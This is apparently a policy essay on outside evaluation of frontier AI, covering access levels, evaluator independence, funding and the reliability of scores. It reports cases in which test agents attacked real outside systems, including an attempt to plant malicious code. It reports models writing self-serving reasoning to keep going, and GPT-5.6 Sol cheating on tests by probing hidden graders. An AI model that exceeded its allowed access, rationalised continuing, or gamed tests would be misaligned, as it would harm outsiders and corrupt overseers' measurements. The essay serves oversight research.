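If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a tester who runs 50 attempts has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of seeing no successes, and she might then report that the model can't do it. If a better-equipped tester gets the same model's success rate up to 20%, the chance of seeing 50 failures falls to 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.001%.

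More attempts would give the tester with the weak set-up a better chance of seeing a success, but she would need 149 for a 95% chance of at least one, while the better-equipped tester would need 14. Even after 10,000 attempts, she would only have a very precise estimate of her own 2% success rate, and she still wouldn't know that an attacker with better tools would succeed ten times as often.

She could at least report that her 50 failures are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, a criminal who made 500 attempts would expect about 30 successes. The true rate could be even higher if the attempts aren't independent. For example, if the same confusing instructions caused all 50 failures, the model might succeed as soon as somebody reworded them.

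Deeper access can sometimes replace repeated attempts. A model generates each word, or part of a word, according to probabilities that a company can let an evaluator see. If the dangerous answer is a single word with a 2% probability, the evaluator can read that figure after one query instead of sampling hundreds of answers. This is much less useful for a break-in that takes a thousand steps and could succeed in many different ways.

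### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They describe access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

They divide the information into training data, the settings in which the company will deploy the model, the company's own test results, and its safety measures. For each, disclosure can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. In the biology example, with minimal disclosure of test results, the company might tell the evaluator only that its trial didn't contradict her findings. With substantial disclosure, she would learn that the trial had 80 participants and that the confidence interval ran from roughly zero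 to 40 points. With comprehensive disclosure, she could read the full internal report and look for mistakes.

The authors combine these into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Queries to a version without refusals and to versions saved during training, visible reasoning, classifiers on or off | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the classifiers' responses | Also activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and direct tests of the classifiers |
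| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, the company's statements about its own tests, and how its safety filters work and perform | Also detailed test methods and deployment settings | Also the contents of datasets, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
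| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |
| Matching phrase in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The phrases in the last row come from the Code, which allows "appropriate" to mean any of them. Matching them to the levels is the paper's own interpretation. For example, it argues that AL1 should include a version with the fewest safeguards because signatories already have to give outside evaluators such a version for monitoring after release, and the risk before release is probably similar. It puts fine-tuning in AL2 because companies have occasionally allowed it. It calls AL3 more innovative because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods, which use a model's internals, on a closed frontier model.

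Some evaluators have had less access than even AL1 specifies. In 2025, outside evaluators got about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Among OpenAI's current assessors, Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months. But during a long evaluation, the company may change the model so much that the results describe a version it never releases.

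One kind of access can't always replace another. A thousand pages of documents are of little use to an evaluator who has only five days to read them. A backdoor may be very hard to find through queries, even for someone who has seen all the training data. But some trades seem reasonable. For example, a company that is nervous about revealing its training methods could show an evaluator fewer documents and let her do more with the model.

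The levels are useful as a menu, but I would be wary of them as a legal standard.

The access levels depend heavily on what companies have already allowed, so if every developer gave less access, the "state of the art" could fall. The labels are also used inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's data as "grey-box" access, meaning partial access to the internals, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, so a contract would do better to list what the evaluator may do. The levels also leave out conversations with staff, which METR's team at Anthropic has and which may be more useful than another set of documents.

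A regulator would do better to start with the claim that needs checking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around verifying or disproving a developer's specific safety claims. If a company claims its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, the evaluator needs access to the filters and time to attack them. If it claims its model has no hidden aims, the evaluator probably needs access to the model's internals, the training records and the staff.

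### Secrets, weights and staff time

Companies have good reasons to worry about deeper access. Someone who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Criminals could use a list of weaknesses in a company's safeguards, or the version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Theft of the model's weights would be worse still, because the thief could run the model indefinitely and train away its refusals.

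Charnock and colleagues also list the risk to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public. That harm is real, but it is a bad reason to limit access, because evaluations are meant to find such behaviour.

The best way to protect the weights is to keep them on the company's servers. The evaluator sends her program there to be run on the model and gets back only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison of techniques, it lets her do everything that full access allows except copy the weights. This addresses most of the concern about theft, but not the concern about what she could learn from the results. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could hide each side's material from the other, so that the company couldn't train its model on her test questions. They still need to become more efficient, and they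 require everyone to be online at the same time.

Companies can protect documents with methods used in other industries, such as reading rooms, escorts, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file. OpenAI used escorts in its pilot with METR and Redwood.

Evaluators can also make themselves easier to trust. METR described its rules in February 2026. It checks new hires' backgrounds and references and trains them with mock interviews in which a colleague asks sensitive questions. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its output. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR also warns staff not to confirm that it lacks access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it can access.

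METR has an outside security certification, SOC 2 Type I, which covers the design of an organisation's controls but not how well they work over time. Its confidentiality policy also limits what the public can learn from the people who know most about unreleased models. METR tells staff to base their comments about companies on public information, and to reserve for official communications any sweeping claim that no company's model can do a particular thing.

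Limited staff time may explain many refusals of access. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and the people who know how to do this usually have other work. A single liaison would help. Common terms, such as the AEF-1 standard's minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, would also help because the two sides would have less to negotiate each time.

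### When the model attacks outsiders

All these precautions are meant to stop people from leaking or stealing things. In the summer of 2026, it became clear that a model under test could also harm people uninvolved in the evaluation.

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own evaluation runs, where it found the three cases of Claude models reaching other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that all three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models didn't need to escape. One fictional target also had the same name as a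 real website.

Nobody was watching closely enough to notice these incidents when they happened. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two victims it had reached by then hadn't detected anything either. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its original search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

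A single mistake at the contractor Irregular affected three of the largest AI companies. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. CyberScoop quotes Irregular's acknowledgement that the unintended connection had led some models to "take offensive security actions in the real world". According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same issue in one evaluation scenario.

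UK AISI's incident is more troubling for test designers because the institute gave the models internet access on purpose. It wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, so it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

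The test conditions had several flaws. Nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, though this doesn't explain every case. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough. It also had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. Its general security system raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped the runs within about an hour.

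Some agents also found and used material that others had left online. This is alarming, and it also means the runs weren't independent, so a tester couldn't safely treat them as 50 separate attempts when calculating results.

These incidents involved testing a model with its classifiers off, which falls within AL1, the lowest of the three access levels. They didn't involve deep access to the model's internals. The danger to outsiders came from what the model could reach, and an evaluator who reads activations or interviews staff doesn't add to that danger. The incidents are therefore not a reasonable argument against white-box access in general, but companies can insist on much better containment when a model has tools and a task that involves hacking.

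### What deeper analysis changed

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of that account after later analysis. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards an explanation that let them continue, and that the company shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

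To test this, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. The model's behavior didn't meaningfully change until the evidence showed unambiguously that the systems were real. The researchers also studied the model's activations, which "weakly suggested" that its statements might sometimes not match its internal state.

This is good evidence that visible reasoning isn't enough, but only modest evidence for white-box access, because the restarts were more informative than the activations. An outside evaluator could probably repeat the restarts without seeing any weights if the company gave her the full transcripts and let her restart the model partway through. METR may get to try something similar, since Anthropic has agreed to give it transcripts and access to employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

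### What testers stopped and changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. UK AISI stopped the related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Irregular paused the tests involved. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that it would review how it handles outside testing, including requests for internet access and reduced safeguards.

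By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed both its internal and its external cyber evaluations, although some high-risk training environments were still paused. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

1. Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
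2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand, under close human supervision.
3. Confirm that the model can complete the task without breaking the rules.
4. Tell the model what is in and out of bounds, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still works if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
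5. Monitor the run as it happens, end it if the model goes out of bounds, and alert a human.

UK AISI is making similar changes. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. SC Media's commentary also sensibly suggests recording the exact configuration behind every run, so that a tester who finds a fault months later can tell which customers' results it affected. Without such a record, a search can easily go wrong, as Anthropic's missed transcripts show.

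Better containment can make a test less realistic. A human attacker can download a tool or look up a newly discovered flaw, but a model in a sealed network can't. If the model succeeds 2% of the time in the sealed network but would succeed 20% of the time with a connection, the safer test underestimates the danger. The tester can copy likely tools and manuals into the network beforehand, but has to guess what the model would have looked for. Anthropic says that when evaluators need internet access, it will work with them to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. That condition is reasonable, but it gives the company a say in how realistic an outsider's test of its model can be.

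## Are there enough evaluators, and can they be independent of the companies?

Even full access to a company's systems would achieve little without skilled people who can use it and report honestly on what they find. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and most of those need something from the AI companies, such as money, computing credits or future access.

### Who can do the work

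Government institutes don't need the companies' money. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press reports $10 million, which is probably the money from Congress alone.

According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. That would be just under $90 million a year, or just under $60 million if Transformer counted only CAISI's money from Congress. The ratio is rough because it relies on press figures, not official budgets. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most the House's spending ceiling allows. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from offering amendments.

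Publicly funded testers are still exposed to politics. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started leading CAISI. Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Government testers will often have worked at AI companies, because many people learn how frontier models work there.

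The independent research organisations are more specialised. METR mostly studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception, Transluce studies behaviours such as manipulation, and SecureBio covers biological risks. None of them can assess a whole company alone. METR lists 22 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, seven of them from 2026. It did 19 in partnership with companies and the other three, on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement.

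Commercial testers can grow faster, but they often have other business with AI developers. In February 2025, the US institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale argued that governments would struggle to meet the demand for testing alone. But its main business was providing training data for AI. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive.

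The large consultancies have the most money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, about 13 times CAISI's funding for 2026.

### How a company can influence its evaluator

Suppose an outside evaluator runs the trial in the biology example and measures an uplift of 20 points, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 40. She could write that the result was above the company's 15-point threshold, or that the trial was too small to settle the question. Both statements are true, but the company would much prefer her to emphasise the trial's size. It could influence her choice in several ways:

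- It chose her, and next year it can choose someone else.
- It pays her, so a harsh report could cost her the next contract.
- It controls her access to future models. This matters even if she works for free, since an evaluator with nothing to evaluate will soon lose her staff and donors.
- It might hire her. AI companies can pay far more than a non-profit, and she may hope to work for one.
- It buys other services from her employer. Her colleagues could then lose a much larger contract because of her report.

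An evaluator with an incentive to favour a company may do so without realising it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives bias findings in management's favour. They also point out that evaluators who used to work for AI companies may still own shares they can't yet sell.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that knows its client may bid for it has a reason to stay on good terms.

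The companies tend to describe independence more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, said that outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence" in appropriate contexts. An evaluator who chooses her own methods has that kind of independence, but she may still worry about her contract.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to test models and their safeguards, and assess alignment.

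Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In a December 2025 deal, they formed a joint business group and planned to train 30,000 people on Claude so that they could help clients use it. In March 2026, Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. Accenture had also projected that its work with AI partners including Anthropic would more than double in the coming year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. If Faculty finds that Claude is unsafe, Accenture, its parent company, will have a harder time selling Claude to clients.

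Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it chose Accenture mainly because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, which informs its approach to safety. Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. It is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but says that "funding should come from pooled or government sources" in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic will also use other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

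Experience with business customers helps in testing ordinary safeguards. It seems much less relevant to testing whether a model is hiding its abilities, although Faculty has its own specialists.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published four weeks later, says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a reasonable argument that it isn't financially dependent. Even if it received all of Anthropic's planned $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small non-profit with one big client would be far more exposed. I don't find this argument very reassuring, because the people who run the Claude partnership have much more at stake than Accenture as a whole.

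### METR works without pay

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, so a company can't threaten to withhold a fee. It also says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. METR does accept free access to models and free tokens (credits for using them), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. This access and these tokens would be expensive to buy, and nobody sells access to unreleased models.

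Evaluators that refuse payment from AI companies can still have social ties to them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

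These are fair concerns, but METR has shown some independence by publishing unwelcome findings about Anthropic in May and again in November. The way it published its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 is less reassuring. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Readers can't tell which wording came from Anthropic.

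### The evaluators' five conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. Several of them would gain work if companies met the conditions. The letter asks for five things:

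1. **Independence.** Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Accenture appears to fail the test on other business. The letter doesn't prohibit ordinary fees.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. OpenAI has four assessors, but all of them work mainly on alignment or monitoring, and none covers biology.
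3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their findings and evidence. Companies could redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests, such as security and intellectual property. Transluce can take concerns to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, but its ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems to break this condition.
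4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need reasonable protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report. METR's refusal of fees helps with the funding. Nothing in the published terms guarantees an evaluator access to the next model.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should get the access that a company gives its own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. METR's terms at Anthropic come close to this, and the terms of OpenAI's pilots don't.

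The redactions to METR's November report are harder to judge under the third condition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. Anthropic's reason for the cuts, that the details could help other developers go faster, might count as protecting intellectual property or public safety. But the letter calls for redactions to expire, and outsiders can't check METR's reasoning until they do.

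### AEF-1 and its gaps

The letter recommends starting with AEF-1, the forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an independent outside evaluation, and cites METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. METR applied the standard in its four-company pilot in the spring, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. All three are evaluators, and a standard that only evaluators adopt can make them more open about the terms they work under but can't oblige companies to offer better ones.

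AEF-1 includes a check on evaluators' employment and requires them to disclose any ownership by a competitor of the company they are evaluating. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that these terms are much too weak. He says that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. He also thinks the standard is too lenient about family and friends, and objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

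To show how this could go wrong, he imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluation group. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with shares to replace the ones he gave up.

The example is extreme, but the forum could close most of these gaps fairly easily. It could ask evaluators about their last two years of work, require them to report job offers they receive during an evaluation, and publish their donors' holdings in AI companies. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

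Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access as leverage over evaluators. No standard for evaluators could, since the company controls access. A contract guaranteeing an evaluator three years of access, regardless of the findings, would help considerably, as would a law that let someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

European regulators are working on similar rules. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how qualified and independent outside evaluators must be.

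### Who should pay?

Company fees are the quickest way to fund evaluations, and they can grow with the industry. But they create conflicts of interest like those in the Accenture case. Fees would be less of a problem if someone other than the company chose the evaluator and set the terms.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund along these lines, to which each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, the top companies were each spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

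This would solve much of the problem with fees, but I see two weaknesses. A company that rents its computers instead of buying them has little capital spending and would pay too little, so total spending on computing would be a fairer basis. And as long as contributions are voluntary, a company can stop paying after a bad report, which a compulsory levy would prevent.

Philanthropy lets evaluators refuse company money, but donors can change their priorities, and some have investments in AI companies. The grants also tend to be small and short. In its 2025 call for work on AI evaluation, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million lasting six months to two years. A grant like that could pay for a good study, but an evaluator can't rely on it to employ specialists for a decade.

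Governments can fund evaluations through taxes, as they do at CAISI and UK AISI. A legislature can sustain this funding for decades, but it can also cut it, and a president can remove the person in charge. Federally funded research centres could have some independence from both the companies and the White House. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists lists centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon as possible assessors. Their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money and have no stake in whether a model passes. However, they do rely on the Defense Department, which also buys AI from these companies.

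A compulsory levy looks like the best of these options for routine audits, with government testers doing the classified work. No country has yet set up such a levy for frontier AI evaluations.

### What happened after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did. For the same reason, Accenture's size doesn't settle whether it is independent.

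Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients several kinds of consulting. The act also requires that a committee of independent directors hire the auditor and that the lead partner be replaced after five years, and it created a board to inspect audit firms. Separate securities rules generally bar direct business relationships between an auditor and its client, so a joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic would almost certainly disqualify an accounting firm from auditing its partner.

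Companies still pay the accountants who audit them, which suggests that client fees can be tolerable with enough rules around them. But those rules work in a market with thousands of listed companies. A big accounting firm that loses one client has plenty of others, whereas an evaluator of frontier AI might have only six possible clients, so losing one would shrink its market by a sixth. Rotating auditors also requires a second qualified team to take over. And accountants check a company's books against detailed, settled standards, which AI evaluators don't have.

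### Where the comparison with bank examiners breaks down

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, but those examiners have a legal right to see records, and the bank can't dismiss them. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because the company can revoke METR's authority, and because METR is too close to the company and has too few staff. METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are mostly confidential, because it can publish what it finds. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could say so publicly, and the company would have to explain why.

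The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its money from fees it charges them. The regulator sets the fees and assigns the examiners, so banks pay for supervision without controlling it. A levy on AI companies could fund evaluation in much the same way.

Banking also shows that legal powers don't guarantee independence. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed commissioned a review of its own supervision from David Beim, a business professor. He found in 2009 that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. People who work in a company's offices every day may start to see things its way, and this could happen to embedded AI evaluators too.

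"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, he notes, get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. METR's six will have to read a huge volume of internal documents while designing their own tests, and he expects them to leave something unreviewed.

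### How many evaluators would annual audits take?

A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of evaluators is serious but that the industry could afford to fix it. The calculation assumes that six developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) each need one audit a year. Each audit covers four areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the company's security and governance.

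Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or two person-years, on one area of risk. The smaller of the two rough estimates below assumes that every area takes that much work. The larger assumes a resident team of six in each area all year, like METR's team at Anthropic. I guessed that a person-year costs $500,000, including overheads but not computing.

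| | Four-month audit | Resident teams |
|---|---|---|
| People per area | 6 | 6 |
| Person-years per company (four areas) | 8 | 24 |
| Person-years for six companies | 48 | 144 |
| Total annual cost | $24 million | $72 million |

METR's team at Anthropic provides six person-years a year if everyone works full time, and Apollo's pilot provides two. Together, that would be enough labor for one four-month audit of one company, but the work is mostly about how models behave and leaves out areas such as biology. METR's and Transluce's work at OpenAI adds to the supply, as do SecureBio, Faculty and the government institutes. The total is still probably well short of 48 person-years, let alone 144.

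The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. The narrow compliance audits that Illinois will require could take much less work, because the auditor wouldn't have to repeat the company's tests. The FRONTIER Act's twice-yearly assessments of the largest developers would take more.

Funding evaluators is the easier problem. Four-month audits would cost about $4 million a year per company, and resident teams about $12 million. The levy that Koivula and Tlaie propose would cover the audits at every company that paid at least $10 million, and most of the cost of resident teams. CAISI's entire $15 million in funding would cover neither.

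Finding the people is harder, and strict independence rules make it harder still. If evaluators spent half their time on audits and the rest on research and training, 48 person-years of auditing would require 96 people. If a rule then excluded anyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the past two years, and a third of the field had done so, the field would need 144 qualified people to supply the same 96. If companies also refused to share evaluators with their rivals, as some have proposed for embedded staff, the six companies would need 24 separate teams.

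One way to fill the gap is to apply the strictest rules only to the people who lead an audit and sign the report. This would be better than relaxing the rules for everyone, which would make the audits worth less. Specialists who had recently worked for an AI company could still run tests if they disclosed this, held no shares in the company under audit and didn't write the conclusions. With Illinois's first audits due in 2028, new evaluation organisations have about a year to hire and train those people.

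## Are evaluation methods reliable enough to carry legal weight?

A well-staffed, independent team of evaluators with all the access it asked for can still produce a result that no law should rely on. Sceptics argue that if a law allows or blocks a model because of a test result, the test has to be valid, meaning that it measures what the law is about. A second competent team should also get much the same result, and the company shouldn't be able to game the test. Many current tests don't meet these standards.

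People who build and test AI models share some of these doubts. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, calls the current evaluation ecosystem "insufficient" and says commonly used benchmarks have validity problems.

Few laws depend on an evaluation score yet. California and New York set no pass mark, and the EU's Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation without specifying a required result. But Executive Order 14409 uses a threshold on a classified hacking benchmark to determine which models it covers, and a law on government review could do the same.

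### What a 50% time horizon measures

METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can go wrong. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, a widely cited measure of what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it works for two hours.

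METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, times them, and estimates the rest. It then runs the model several times on each task, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's predicted chance of success is

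*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 10 and β = 1, the model has a 67% chance on a five-hour task, 50% on a ten-hour task and 33% on a 20-hour task.

### One model, three results

METR (2026) had fairly good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its agent software, and answers to questions about risk. But METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on its standard agent set-up.

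METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR looks for cheating with software and by hand, and several people review the flagged attempts, so the final score partly depends on their judgement.

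METR then had to decide how to score the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 20%, which suggests a horizon well below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, which suggests a horizon well above 20 hours. If the evaluator discards the six attempts, the rate is 50%, but based on only four attempts.

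Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. The two larger ones also far exceed what its tasks can measure, since no task takes a person more than 30 hours and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

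METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research, couldn't fully automate AI research, and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well have been right, but a court would find it hard to use in enforcing a numerical limit.

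OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Other choices that move the score

The score can shift a lot even when cheating isn't the issue. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut this to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

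In another check, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this was better than the model's real performance. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so the curve crossed 50% at a longer task length. Under a legal limit on time horizons, a company could therefore lower its model's score by making the model better at easy tasks. Other ways of fitting the curve are less sensitive to this, and METR finds that the results of reasonable choices generally stay within its confidence intervals, though these are very wide.

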